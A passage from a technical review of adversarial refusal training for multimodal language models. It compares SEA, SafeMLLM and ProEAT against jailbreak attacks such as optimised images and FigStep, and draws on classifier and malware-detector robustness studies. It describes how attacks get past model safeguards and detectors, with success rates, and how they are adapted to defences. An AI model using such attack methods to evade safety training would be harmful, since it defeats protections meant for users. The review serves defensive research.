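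VLGuard, which trains refusal on real pictures, left the two LLaVA models with an average ASR of 62% on images optimised to make the model comply, compared with 67% without training. On the 7B model the ASR rose from 75% to 88%. Yet VLGuard reduced the ASR to 1% on FigStep and 0% on MM-SafetyBench, about as well as SafeMLLM did. The advantage of the free vectors is therefore against attacks that use optimisation. Part of that advantage doesn't require vectors in the image's position. Continuous adversarial training of the language model alone, which perturbs text embeddings, lowered the six-model average ASR from 64% to 19.83%.

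The FigStep result goes beyond what the covering argument predicts. In training, the harmful request was always in the text, but FigStep puts it in a picture and uses the text only to ask the model to answer it. The trained models may recognise the request when they read it in the picture, which would mean that refusal has carried over from written text to text in an image. They may also have become more likely to refuse any prompt in this format, even a harmless one. Testing them on harmless questions in the same format would help to distinguish these explanations.

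Yin and colleagues published the work at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference, and the figures may have changed. A summary on the website Paper Notes gives different average rates from the table, both before and after training. They fall from 51.33% to 5.17% for images optimised to make the model comply, from 38.00% to 1.00% for FigStep and from 26.62% to 2.27% for MM-SafetyBench. The reductions would still be large, but the near-zero averages in the table may be a little too favourable.

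### Free vectors compared with optimised images

In an appendix, Yin and colleagues tested whether training on real images would have worked better. One variant replaces the eight vectors before the request with an actual image and optimises its pixels, so an image can always produce the embeddings in that position. The vectors after the request remain free. Another variant uses a form of latent adversarial training, which alters activations inside the model. It perturbs the image and text representations at the language model's input and at four of its later layers. Yin and colleagues then attacked all the trained models with images optimised to make them comply.

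| Model | What the attack changes in training | Seconds per iteration | Memory (GB) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | Free vectors (SafeMLLM) | 20.7 | 30.3 | 6 |
| LLaVA-7B | Pixels of a real image | 84.4 | 32.9 | 5 |
| LLaVA-7B | Internal activations | 55.7 | 31.9 | 10 |
| LLaVA-13B | Free vectors (SafeMLLM) | 38.7 | 57.5 | 0 |
| LLaVA-13B | Pixels of a real image | 263.6 | 66.1 | 0 |
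| LLaVA-13B | Internal activations | 192.4 | 64.2 | 3 |

This is the paper's most direct evidence for transfer. The test attack optimises the pixels of an image, so the variant with real images trained on nearly the same kind of input as the test, yet it did no better. On the 7B model, free vectors led to one more unsafe answer in 100, which is a tie, and even the four-answer gap to internal activations could be chance. SEA's embeddings also tied with generated images, although that experiment used harmful content rather than attacks.

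Free vectors also take much less compute, because each attack step on an image has to process all 576 of its embeddings. At the rates in the table, 250 iterations on the 13B model would take under three hours with free vectors and more than 18 with optimised images.

However, the comparison covers only one attack on two sizes of the same model, and the 13B result is weak evidence because almost any version of the training works on that model. When Yin and colleagues removed components of SafeMLLM one at a time, the attack success rate on LLaVA-13B never went above 1%. They suggest that its language model, Vicuna-1.5, had already learned to refuse many harmful requests. InstructBLIP-13B was more sensitive to such changes and would have been a better test, but the comparison with optimised images leaves it out.

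The variant with real images may also have trained against a weaker attack. It appears to use the same 40-step loop, and 40 steps may achieve less through an image encoder than directly on the embeddings. If so, the tie shows that free vectors match optimised images when both get the same number of steps, but a longer search over pixels might still give better results.

### Why eight vectors can't cover a picture

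The coverage condition, taken literally, fails. SafeMLLM's search covers sequences of eight embeddings placed before the request, but LLaVA-1.5 turns every picture into a longer sequence, so the sets R and S have no element in common. The mismatch is smaller but remains for MiniGPT-4-7B, which represents a picture with 64 embeddings.

The vectors start as word embeddings and move for only 40 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, so they probably also stay far from image embeddings, which have much larger norms. In a model like Qwen3-VL, visual embeddings also enter at later layers, which training on input-layer vectors would not cover.

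One of the ablations suggests that the method's effect doesn't come from coverage. Yin and colleagues trained the three 13B models with only one of the two groups of vectors and attacked them with images optimised to make them comply. The figures are again ASR in percent.

| Vectors in training | MiniGPT-4-13B | InstructBLIP-13B | LLaVA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 65 | 85 | 59 |
| Only after the request | 5 | 23 | 1 |
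| Only before the request | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In these tests the image always comes before the request, so vectors placed after the request cover none of the positions that an image occupies. Training on those vectors alone still reduced the average from about 70% to about 10%, so most of the protection arises without covering the image's positions. Position clearly matters for InstructBLIP, though, where the figure is 1% after training on vectors before the request and 23% after training on vectors after it.

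A looser explanation fits better. Adversarial images and free vectors differ in number, length and position, but both work by making a compliant opening more probable, and training may teach the language model to stick to its refusal whatever the source of that pressure. This would be transfer in the sense that matters for users, but it would rest on experience with particular attacks, without the guarantee that the covering argument offers. None of the versions drops both groups of vectors, so the experiment doesn't show how much training on the written refusals alone would achieve.

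One way to improve coverage is to use more vectors. Yin and colleagues tried groups of 2, 8, 32 and 64 on MiniGPT-4-13B. The defence improved up to 32 and got worse at 64, which they attribute to training becoming harder. If they are right, the two conditions conflict, because a larger set contains more of what real files could produce, but an optimiser with a fixed number of steps is less likely to find the worst cases in it.

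### How hard the attackers tried

The search condition is harder to check because nobody knows the true worst case, so the practical substitute is to attack the trained model as strongly as possible. Yin and colleagues made their test demanding by giving the attacker full access to the weights and no limit on how much the image could change, but they used a modest amount of computation. For the 1.50% figure, they optimised one image for 100 steps on 25 questions, then used the same image with 100 other questions. An attacker who optimised a separate image for each request, ran the search for longer or restarted it from several points would have a better chance of succeeding.

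They took these settings from the papers that introduced the attacks, which tested them on models without such a defence. A budget large enough to break those models may be too small to break one trained to resist. The attack also has the same goal as the one used in training, a reply that opens with agreement. A model could become very good at resisting attacks with that goal and remain weak against attacks with a different one.

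The results for images optimised towards toxic text are somewhat reassuring on both points. That attack ran for 5,000 steps and aimed at toxic text in general, not at agreement with a request. With SafeMLLM, the attack still produced only one unsafe answer out of 240. But it was the weaker of the two image attacks on the untrained models, and it was tested on only 40 requests per model.

No independent test of SafeMLLM under stronger attacks appears to have been published, although its LLaVA-7B weights and evaluation code are public. Yin and colleagues didn't test audio or video, and they warn that the method may be ineffective there. The covering argument would apply to those inputs too, since they also reach the language model as embeddings. But a video can occupy many more positions than a picture, so eight vectors would be an even rougher substitute for one.

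### Training on altered files and on the projector

*Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses a method, ProEAT, that trains only on inputs that a user could send. Its attack alters the pixels of real photographs by at most 8/255 of the colour range and searches for real text tokens to add to the request. The data combine 520 harmful questions with photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, and the training updates both the projector and the language model.

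SafeMLLM's projector never meets an attack during training. ProEAT begins with the projector and lowers

‖P(M(z′)) − P(M(z))‖²,

where z is a photograph and z′ its altered version. The loss falls as the projector returns more similar embeddings for the two, so this step tries to shrink the set of embeddings that an attacker can reach. The later joint training teaches the model to refuse when the image and the text have both been altered.

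On LLaVA-1.5-7B, ProEAT reduced the average attack success rate over five kinds of attack from 45.2% to 5.4%. The rate fell from 26.6% to 0.2% on Bunny and from 43.4% to 6.8% on mPLUG-Owl2. Lu, Pang and colleagues also simulated attackers who know about the defence and adapt to it. Out of 100 attempts with each of three methods, the successes on LLaVA fell from 68, 98 and 100 to 2, 8 and 8. SafeMLLM has no comparable result for adaptive attacks.

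Some of ProEAT's gains may not come from refusals. The projector step contains no refusals, but it alone reduced the ASR on FigStep from 36% to 4%. A projector can lower the step's loss by discarding detail, and one that returned the same embeddings for every picture would bring the loss to zero. ProEAT's projector doesn't go nearly that far, since accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 55% to 53%. But it may blur letters enough that the model can no longer read the harmful request. Lu, Pang and colleagues compare the effect of a stronger version to image purification, which cleans a picture before the model receives it.

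In one experiment directly relevant to free vectors, they replaced the search for text tokens with an attack on the text's embeddings and kept the altered photographs. The table gives the ASR in percent on LLaVA.

| Text attack in training | FigStep | Pictures related to the request | Average of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 36 | 32 | 45 |
| Embeddings | 41 | 0 | 12 |
| Real tokens | 7 | 27 | 7 |
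| Real tokens, as given in the main results | 18 | 0 | 5 |

The model trained with embeddings did slightly worse on FigStep than the untrained one. This is the clearest failure of transfer among these results, and it contrasts with SafeMLLM's 0% on the same kind of picture. For pictures related to the request, the order reverses, and embeddings do much better than real tokens. However, the bottom two rows appear to describe the same method, with the same accuracy of 57.7% on ordinary questions, yet they differ by 11 points on FigStep and by 27 on the related pictures. Differences of that size between embeddings and tokens could therefore come from variation between runs or from an error in one of the tables.

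A test on Bunny better supports searching over continuous values. Training with altered images and unaltered text left an average attack success rate of 7%, while training with altered text and unaltered images left it at 27%, no better than the untrained model. The token search ran for only ten steps, and training against a weak attack teaches the model little. An optimiser can follow the gradient directly in pixels or embeddings, but with tokens it has to try substitutions, so it needs far more computation to find an equally bad case. This is a stronger reason to prefer free vectors to real text than to real images, because pixels are also close to continuous.

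A more robust encoder could make the task easier for either method. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that encoders with large-scale adversarial training on images and text resist altered images better than encoders with lighter fine-tuning. Adversarially training the full multimodal model added more robustness. In the covering argument, a robust encoder shrinks R, because small pixel changes move its embeddings less. SafeMLLM keeps each model's original encoder, so its language model has to withstand the full range of embeddings that altered images can produce.

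## The case against transfer: training away from real data

SEA and SafeMLLM both teach a model to refuse by training its answers to optimised embeddings. A model could satisfy this training by learning to detect these embeddings and refuse whenever they appear, without changing how it answers questions about photographs.

Optimised embeddings should be easy to tell apart from real ones. SEA's embeddings all point in nearly the same direction, and SafeMLLM uses far fewer embeddings than a real picture produces. In SafeMLLM's training data, every harmful request comes with optimised embeddings and every harmless one with a real picture, so the model can fit the data by refusing whenever it detects optimised embeddings. It could just as well learn to refuse harmful text, since the requests also differ, but the loss doesn't require it to.

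In a linear model, refusal training on optimised inputs can fail to transfer to real ones. Suppose the model gives each input x the score w · x and refuses when the score is high. A training step that raises the score of an optimised input e adds ηe to w, where η is a small positive number. This changes the score of a real input r by η(e · r). If e is at right angles to every real input, the change is zero, and training on e has no effect on the scores of real inputs, however long it continues.

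In less extreme cases, some of the effect carries over to real inputs. Suppose e is the sum of a part a, which lies in the space that real inputs span, and a part b at right angles to that space. The step raises the score of e by η(|a|² + |b|²), but it raises the score of a real input equal to a by only η|a|². If b is three times as long as a, the real input gets a tenth of the effect, and training may end before its score is high enough to cause a refusal. In a deep network, the relevant vectors are roughly the internal features that the inputs produce. Training on one embedding can therefore still affect the score of another at right angles to it if both produce similar features.

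### Image classifiers on and off the data manifold

Older work on image classifiers gives this argument some support. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, asked whether adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a model fail) stay on the data manifold. Nobody knows the exact manifold of natural pictures, so they built a dataset with a known one. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random, and the program that draws the letters defines the manifold. For each class of handwritten characters, clothing and faces, they approximated the manifold by training a generative model that turns a short code into a picture.

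They attacked the classifiers by changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each altered letter, they then searched for the closest picture that the drawing program could produce. The search almost always returned the original letter, which means the alteration was nearly perpendicular to the manifold of pictures the program could draw. For handwritten characters, they used each picture's 50 nearest neighbours as a rough local manifold and found the same.

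There is a simple reason to expect this. A well-trained classifier has almost the same low loss g on all natural pictures close to a given picture x. For a natural picture x′ near x, therefore,

0 ≈ g(x′) − g(x) ≈ ∇g(x) · (x′ − x),

so the gradient is at right angles to the directions in which natural pictures vary. An attack that follows the gradient leaves the manifold. Something similar probably happens at the start of SEA's search. A model would describe faint natural variations on a blank image as blank, so the loss for "a bomb" is nearly flat along them, and the gradient points elsewhere.

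Stutz and colleagues also tested on-manifold attacks, which change the code that the generator turns into a picture. The altered pictures look like natural variations, such as an 8 without its tail. They then trained classifiers on 250 to 40,000 pictures. With more training data, the classifiers made fewer errors on new pictures, and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed, except in classifiers with adversarial training.

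Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness on the manifold is essentially generalisation, since an on-manifold adversarial example is a plausible picture that the classifier gets wrong. Adversarial training with such examples improved accuracy considerably on the font dataset and less on handwritten characters. The benefit largely disappeared on clothing, where the generative model was a poorer approximation. Ordinary adversarial training needed about 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of normal training, which Stutz and colleagues attribute to the noise-like patterns that the classifier has to learn on top of its actual task.

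So a classifier can improve on natural pictures without becoming more robust off the manifold. Refusal training on optimised embeddings relies on the opposite effect, in which training off the manifold improves behaviour on it. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*. They trained classifiers on ordinary adversarial examples, on ones from a generative model, or on both, and attacked each classifier with both kinds. The table gives accuracy under attack in percent, so higher is better. MNIST contains handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 contains photographs.

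| Training | MNIST, ordinary attack | MNIST, on-manifold attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary attack | CIFAR-10, on-manifold attack | ImageNet, ordinary attack | ImageNet, on-manifold attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.92 | 10.74 | 5.39 | 3.41 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary adversarial examples | 95.51 | 15.53 | 50.18 | 8.51 | 38.88 | 7.23 |
| On-manifold examples | 2.11 | 96.78 | 3.21 | 26.66 | 0.03 | 27.53 |
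| Both | 95.70 | 96.03 | 49.77 | 28.54 | 37.86 | 20.53 |

On MNIST, ordinary adversarial training made the classifier almost immune to the attack it had trained against, but raised its accuracy against the on-manifold attack by only 5 points, compared with 86 points from training with on-manifold examples. Ordinary adversarial training achieved about 6% of the gain from on-manifold training on MNIST, 22% on CIFAR-10 and 26% on ImageNet, so most of the benefit did not carry over. Training on both kinds of example worked nearly as well against each attack as training for that attack alone, except on ImageNet, where accuracy against the on-manifold attack was 7 points lower.

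Part of the gap may exist because the on-manifold attacks were larger, since a small change to the generator's code can change many pixels by a lot. Xiao and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 with attacks of limited size, restricted to the directions in which the training pictures vary most or least. With 500 directions, a standard classifier's accuracy fell to 12% for the directions of most variation and 22% for those of least, as they expected. Their result for an adversarially trained classifier is hard to interpret. They report lower accuracy for the directions of least variation (58.74%) than for those of most (66.43%), which contradicts their conclusion. Both figures are also below the 73.22% they report for an unrestricted attack, which should be at least as damaging as a restricted attack of the same size.

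Their mathematical analysis is clearer. For a simplified problem with two classes of normally distributed data, Xiao and colleagues work out what ordinary adversarial training learns. In a direction where the data have variance λ, the trained model behaves as if the variance were larger by the factor

1/2 + 1/(Lλ) + √(1/4 + 1/(Lλ)),

where L is a constant that is larger for weaker attacks. With L = 1, the factor is about 1.2 for a variance of 10 and about 13.7 for a variance of 0.1. A model relies less on a direction if it assumes more variance there. Adversarial training therefore mostly teaches the model to ignore directions in which natural data hardly differ, and changes little in the directions in which they differ most.

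These classifiers are small by current standards. Both studies compare natural pictures with altered, unnatural ones, and neither includes an input that no file could produce.

### Detectors trained on examples that no working file could produce

Malware detection is a closer comparison. A detector converts a file into a list of numbers, its features, and then classifies the list. An attacker has to deliver a file that still works, but a researcher can change the features directly, much as SEA changes embeddings. Many of the resulting lists don't correspond to any working file.

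The motive is also similar, because realistic attacks are slow to produce. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, needed 45 seconds to make one working variant of a malicious Windows program and 0.002 seconds to change its features directly. They tested whether the unrealistic examples could replace the realistic ones in three areas: text classification, malware detection and the detection of botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, had earlier asked the same question about malicious PDF files. Their test attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a PDF and runs each variant in an isolated environment to confirm that it still does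 harm.

The table shows the percentage of realistic attacks that each model withstood. The PDF results are from Tong and colleagues, and the others are from Dyrmishi and colleagues.

| Model | No adversarial training | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: film reviews | 12.22 | 19.57 | 27.51 |
| Text: offensive tweets | 18.45 | 28.01 | 44.95 |
| Text: news topics | 32.37 | 39.87 | 45.72 |
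| Botnet: Neris | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet: Rbot | 84.85 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet: Virut | 70.84 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 76.25 | 76.83 | 95.24 |
| PDF structure: SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 96 |
| PDF structure: Hidost | 2 | 70 | 98 |
| PDF content: PDFRate-R | 2 | 100 | 96 |

The results range from no benefit to complete protection, and whether the examples were physically possible doesn't explain the difference. Botnet traffic has to obey simple rules, such as total bytes equalling the number of connections times the bytes per connection. None of the unrealistic botnet examples satisfied the rules that Dyrmishi and colleagues checked, yet training on them gave complete protection. For malware, they also tried the MoEvA2 attack, whose examples satisfied all the rules they had written down. Training on those left the detector at 75.75%, slightly worse than before.

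Dyrmishi and colleagues found a better explanation in how the attacks moved the examples. They compared the changes that the unrealistic and realistic attacks made to each original. For botnets, the cosine similarity between the two changes was between 0.88 and 0.97, and both attacks relied mainly on one feature, the number of bytes sent from a particular port. For malware, the similarity was 0.39. The realistic malware attack also moved examples about 42 times the distance to the nearest harmless file, compared with 0.02 times for the unrealistic attacks.

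The malware result may slightly understate how much training on unrealistic examples can help. The detector was a random forest, which has no gradients, so Dyrmishi and colleagues computed the gradient-based examples on a separate neural network. Some of those examples may never have fooled the forest. That doesn't explain the failure of MoEvA2, which uses a genetic algorithm and needs no gradients.

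In the text experiments, the unrealistic attack misspelled words ("pKorly executed comedy") and the realistic ones replaced them with synonyms. Anyone can type a misspelling, so these examples are unnatural but possible. The two kinds of change were similar in direction and size, but the misspelled examples covered a smaller region. For positive film reviews, the synonym examples were 72% more spread out. This may be why misspellings gave only a third to a little over half of the benefit in the table.

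Dyrmishi and colleagues found no lasting improvement from more of the same examples, whether they ran the text training for four times as long or raised the number of malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000. If this carries over to SEA, generating more embeddings from the same blank image would add little. Starting from varied real pictures might help more.

Tong and colleagues traced their failures to changes that no attacker would make. SL2013 and Hidost check a PDF for particular paths in its internal structure. An optimiser that can change any feature may remove the path that runs the malicious code, which makes the attack harmless. They identified the few features that an attacker can't change individually without breaking the attack, and kept them fixed during the search. There were 8 such features out of 6,087 for SL2013 and 7 out of 961 for Hidost. After retraining, still without any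 realistic examples, SL2013 withstood 87% of attacks, up from 62%, and Hidost withstood 100%, up from 70%.

A comparable change for embeddings would be to hold constant properties that all pictures share and optimise the rest. SEA already holds the number of vectors constant, but SafeMLLM holds neither their number nor their typical length constant.

Training on real attacks, however, can also fail to protect against other attacks. Tong and colleagues tested their detectors against attacks that none of them had trained on. MalGAN evaded most of the detectors trained on EvadeML every time, but it never evaded those trained on altered features with the essential ones fixed. Another attack, which disguised the names of PDF commands, reduced the EvadeML-trained version of PDFRate-R to 30%, while the version trained on altered features stayed at 100%. In the SafeMLLM experiments, training on VLGuard's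 real pictures similarly left models vulnerable to optimised images.

### Pictures with the wrong labels

The best-known result on the other side comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They took each training picture x, chose a new class t at random, and changed the pixels slightly to minimise

L(x′, t) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

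where L is the loss of an ordinary classifier and ε is a small limit. A picture of a dog might become one that the classifier calls a cat, although a person still sees a dog. They stored it with the label "cat". After doing this for the whole training set, they trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

The new classifier was 63.3% accurate on CIFAR-10, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. Training on the original pictures gave 95.3%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, the accuracies were 87.9% and 96.6%.

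A stricter version of the experiment gave all pictures of a class the same wrong label, for instance "cat" for all dogs. A classifier that learned from the visible content would call real dogs cats and get almost every test picture wrong. Accuracy on real test pictures was still 43.7% for CIFAR-10 and 64.4% for the restricted ImageNet.

Ilyas and colleagues explain this with what they call non-robust features, which are patterns in natural pictures that help to predict the class but that a small change to the pixels can reverse. To make the classifier call a dog a cat, the optimiser adds patterns that real pictures of cats contain and people don't notice. This supports the claim by Lu and colleagues that training images needn't be understandable to humans. It also rules out the most general form of the sceptical argument, since these classifiers learned about natural pictures from unnatural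 examples that a person would plainly see as mislabelled.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that not every successful alteration contains such patterns. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got similar accuracies, 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the stricter version. They then optimised the pictures to fool one network while other networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points, still recognised the original class. Training on these pictures gave accuracies of 11.3% and 7.8%, no better than guessing. Crawford and colleagues call such alterations "adversarial bugs" because they exploit weaknesses specific to one network and carry no information about natural pictures.

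Bugs are also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, rotations and colour changes, about 86% of the bug pictures went back to their original class, while ordinary adversarial pictures kept their new class 95% of the time. One could test SEA's embeddings similarly, by adding small random changes and checking whether the model still describes them as a bomb.

Bugs were common when the attack could change the pixels only a little. With a limit of 3/255, about 40% of the successful attacks on an ordinary network left the features it shares with other networks almost unchanged. With a limit of 8/255, 0.2% did. This drop doesn't show that SEA and SafeMLLM, which set no such limit, rely on shared features, because a pixel attack can only produce embeddings that pictures can have. An optimiser that works on embeddings can also move in directions that no picture uses, and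 the model's response there may be arbitrary.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model* explains the relabelling result by geometry alone.

In that account, a classifier's boundary runs very close to the natural pictures. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) illustrates this with cats and guacamole, where the boundary runs just above the guacamole and just below the cats. To turn guacamole into "cat", the attack moves the picture up by 2ε, across the boundary. A new classifier trained on the moved pictures puts its boundary about ε below them, which is still ε above the original guacamole, so the originals end up on the correct side. On this explanation, the altered pictures are useful because each lies close to a natural one and shows where the first classifier's boundary runs. Examples far from any natural picture wouldn't show this.

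We can infer little from either explanation about embeddings outside the encoder's range. The relabelling experiment used only actual image files, each slightly different from a natural picture. Ilyas and colleagues also define a useful feature by its correlation with the class across natural data, and a direction in which the embeddings of natural pictures never vary cannot correlate with the class. An optimised embedding that leads to "a bomb" through such directions would be closer to a bug than to a feature.

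Even so, a bug might be enough for refusal training. In the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues and by Crawford and colleagues, a new network had to learn the classes from scratch, and one network's bugs are no use for training another. SEA trains the same model it used to optimise the embeddings. If a bug in that model maps a strange embedding to the model's usual internal representation of a bomb, training could attach the refusal to that representation. The refusal would then carry over to photographs of bombs, even though no other model would map the embedding to a bomb.

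### How much of this applies to refusal

The classifiers in these studies had to learn their whole task from the training data, which is probably harder than teaching a model to link content it already recognises to refusals it already gives. Xiao and colleagues tested whether a classifier keeps its answer when an attacker alters a picture, but a user who uploads an ordinary photograph of a bomb hasn't altered anything. Poor results against on-manifold attacks therefore don't directly predict a failure to refuse.

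The comparison with classifiers fits SafeMLLM better, because SafeMLLM is trained against attacks and is attacked in use. The classifier results suggest that protection depends on whether free vectors and optimised images affect the model in similar ways. The two tied on LLaVA, which suggests that they do, at least for attacks that aim at a compliant opening. An attack that works through the natural content of a picture could still succeed, as such attacks did against the adversarially trained classifiers.

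Both methods greatly reduced unsafe answers on real files, which contradicts the strongest sceptical prediction, that behaviour on real files would stay the same. A sceptic can still argue that much of the reduction came from the text in the training examples, and that low loss on the training vectors is poor evidence of transfer by itself. *Does Order Matter*, a paper on robustness theory, describes a familiar problem of this kind.

 

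According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), a model can have a low error on the adversarial examples it trained on and a high error on new ones, and further training can increase the error on new ones. This gap appears even when both sets come from the same kind of attack. It could be larger when a model trains on embedding vectors that no file can produce and is then used on real images or sounds.

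Current work on classifiers tries to keep the search for adversarial examples near real data. The method in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) changes the pixels to increase

ℓ(x + δ) − λ · d(x + δ),

where ℓ is the classifier's loss, δ is the change to the picture x, and d measures how far the picture's internal features are from those typical of its class. The penalty λ · d discourages changes that take the picture away from real examples. SEA could use a similar penalty on the distance between its embeddings and those of real pictures. Ordinary harmless pictures might be enough to estimate that distance, so developers would still not need to collect harmful ones.

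The comparison that Dyrmishi and colleagues made between attacks would also be easy to repeat for SEA. One could measure the cosine similarity between the change from the blank image's embedding to SEA's embedding of a bomb and the change from the blank image's embedding to that of a bomb photograph. A similarity near 0.9, as with the botnets, would favour transfer, and one near 0.4, as with the malware, would count against it. Even a low value wouldn't rule out transfer, because the model's later layers could still turn both embeddings into similar internal features.

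## Whether optimised vectors and real inputs share internal features

Refusal training on one input changes a model's behaviour on another only to the extent that the model processes the two similarly. Even if a model describes both an optimised vector and a real input as a bomb, it may process them differently.

### A shortcut in a linear refusal score

The linear model described earlier refuses when the score w · x is high. Suppose its inputs are combinations of four perpendicular unit vectors. The vector h represents harmful content, g represents harmless content, u is a trace that the optimiser leaves in every embedding it makes, and v is a feature that all real pictures share. A synthetic embedding of a bomb is h + 3u, and a photograph of a bomb is h + v.

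Now train the model to give the synthetic embedding a score of 1. Many weights would do this, and gradient descent from w = 0 finds the smallest, which are

w = (h + 3u) / 10.

With these weights the photograph scores only 0.1, because the model has mostly learned to respond to u. A synthetic embedding of a cake, g + 3u, would score 0.9. The model would answer questions about the photograph of the bomb and come close to refusing questions about the cake.

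Next, add the synthetic cake to the training data with a target of −1. The smallest weights that meet both targets are

w = h − g.

The trace u appears in both examples, which have opposite targets, so it can't be used to tell them apart and its weight falls to zero. The photograph of the bomb now scores 1. Training on harmless optimised embeddings has removed the shortcut of refusing an input because it is optimised, even though the training data still contain no real pictures.

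Real harmless pictures can instead make transfer worse. If the harmless example is a photograph of a cake, g + v, the smallest weights are (h + 3u)/10 − (g + v)/2, and the photograph of the bomb scores 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. The score is lower than it would be without any harmless example because the model has learned to treat v, the mark of a real picture, as a sign of harmlessness. SafeMLLM's data have a similar form, except that its requests contain harmful text. A developer who mixed SEA's harmful embeddings with ordinary questions about pictures would run the same risk.

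The remedy also depends on the harmful and harmless synthetic embeddings having the same trace. If the cosine similarity between their traces is ρ, the photograph of the bomb scores 1/(10 − 9ρ). The score is 1 when the traces are identical, 0.53 when ρ = 0.9 and 0.18 when ρ = 0.5. The harmless embeddings should therefore be made with the same starting point, optimiser and stopping rule as the harmful ones.

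### The same calculation for a neural network

For a network, let f(x) be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a compliant answer, and let ∇f(x) be its gradient with respect to the weights in training. A small step along η∇f(e) raises the score of a training input e. It changes the score of another input r by approximately

η · K(r, e), where K(r, e) = ∇f(r) · ∇f(e).

The function K is called the neural tangent kernel. The step raises the score of e by about η · K(e, e), so the share of the effect that carries over to r is about K(r, e)/K(e, e). In the linear model, ∇f(x) is x, and the ratio for the photograph is 1/10.

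With several training inputs, scores that start at zero and a squared-error loss, full training leads to

f(r) = kᵀ G⁻¹ y.

Here y is the vector of targets, k is the vector of kernel values between r and each training input, and G is the matrix of kernel values between pairs of training inputs. For the synthetic bomb and cake, G has 10 on its diagonal and 9 elsewhere, k is (1, 0) and y is (1, −1), so the formula again gives the photograph a score of 1.

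The formula is exact only if K stays fixed during training. K stays nearly fixed in extremely wide networks, but for ordinary fine-tuning the formula is only a rough guide. Lu and colleagues update all the weights of the models they train for two or three epochs, so K probably changes.

The kernel also gives "shared internal features" a precise meaning. Suppose a layer multiplies its incoming activation a by a weight matrix, and the gradient that comes back to the layer's output is b. For a single token, that layer's contribution to K(r, e) is

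(a_r · a_e) × (b_r · b_e).

For inputs with many tokens, the full kernel K is the sum of this product over all pairs of positions and over only the trained layers. K can therefore be large even for inputs that look unrelated at the first layer.

### Whether SEA's harmless examples had embeddings

SEA's training set includes 1,000 harmless requests, so it could contain the harmless optimised embeddings that the linear example requires. Lu and colleagues don't say whether it does, and the evidence in their paper is mixed. They report optimisation success rates and times over 3,000 samples, which is the whole set, and their notation assigns an embedding to every example. But the procedure begins by extracting a harmful phrase, which a harmless request doesn't have, and all the examples in the prompt for that step are harmful. The code could show whether the set contains these embeddings, but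 they had not released it by August 2026.

SEA's results on real files show that the model did not learn only to refuse inputs with traces of optimisation, but it could still have learned this shortcut alongside something more useful. One could test this by optimising embeddings of cakes and bicycles with the same procedure, showing them to the trained model with harmless questions, and counting the refusals. A high count would mean that the traces themselves trigger refusal.

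### Optimised pictures in an image classifier

Researchers have more directly compared how image classifiers process optimised and natural inputs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) studied feature visualisations, which are pictures optimised to activate one unit of a network as strongly as possible and used to learn what that unit detects. They tested whether Inception-V1, an older classifier, processes these pictures as it does natural ones, using units in the last layer, where each unit stands for a known class.

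The comparison at every layer used the rank correlation between two pictures' activations, scaled so that 1 is the usual similarity between natural pictures of the same class, such as two cats, and 0 is the usual similarity between natural pictures of different classes. Visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, the activations from the optimised cat were about as similar to those from photographs of pizza as to those from photographs of cats. The similarity rose only in the last third. Cosine similarity and ordinary correlation gave the same pattern.

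If optimised embeddings behaved like this in a language model, the earlier layers would transfer refusal equally to harmless and harmful pictures, so any selective transfer would have to come from the later layers. Even there, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, similar activations don't prove that the network reached them by the same path.

SEA optimises less aggressively than feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and usually drives the unit well beyond its activation on natural pictures. SEA starts from a blank image's embedding and stops once the right words appear. However, feature visualisation still produces a picture, whereas SEA can produce an embedding that the encoder could not output for any input.

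Geirhos and colleagues also showed that a network can process natural pictures and visualisations through different units. They connected six units so that the output copied a "feather" unit for natural pictures and a "donut" unit for visualisations. One of the six detected the kind of input, with 99.49% accuracy on new pictures, and shut off the branch for the other kind. Adding such circuits throughout the last layer reduced ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

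They also built a version without a detector, adding units with a bias so negative that natural pictures never activated them, but the stronger activations of a visualisation did. All 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50, another classifier, then produced nearly the same visualisation, and the model's accuracy didn't change.

Refusal training could in principle create a similar unit that responds to optimised embeddings but never to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues designed their unit deliberately, so their experiments show that this separation is possible but don't establish how often ordinary training would produce it.

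### Learned prompts whose nearest words mean something else

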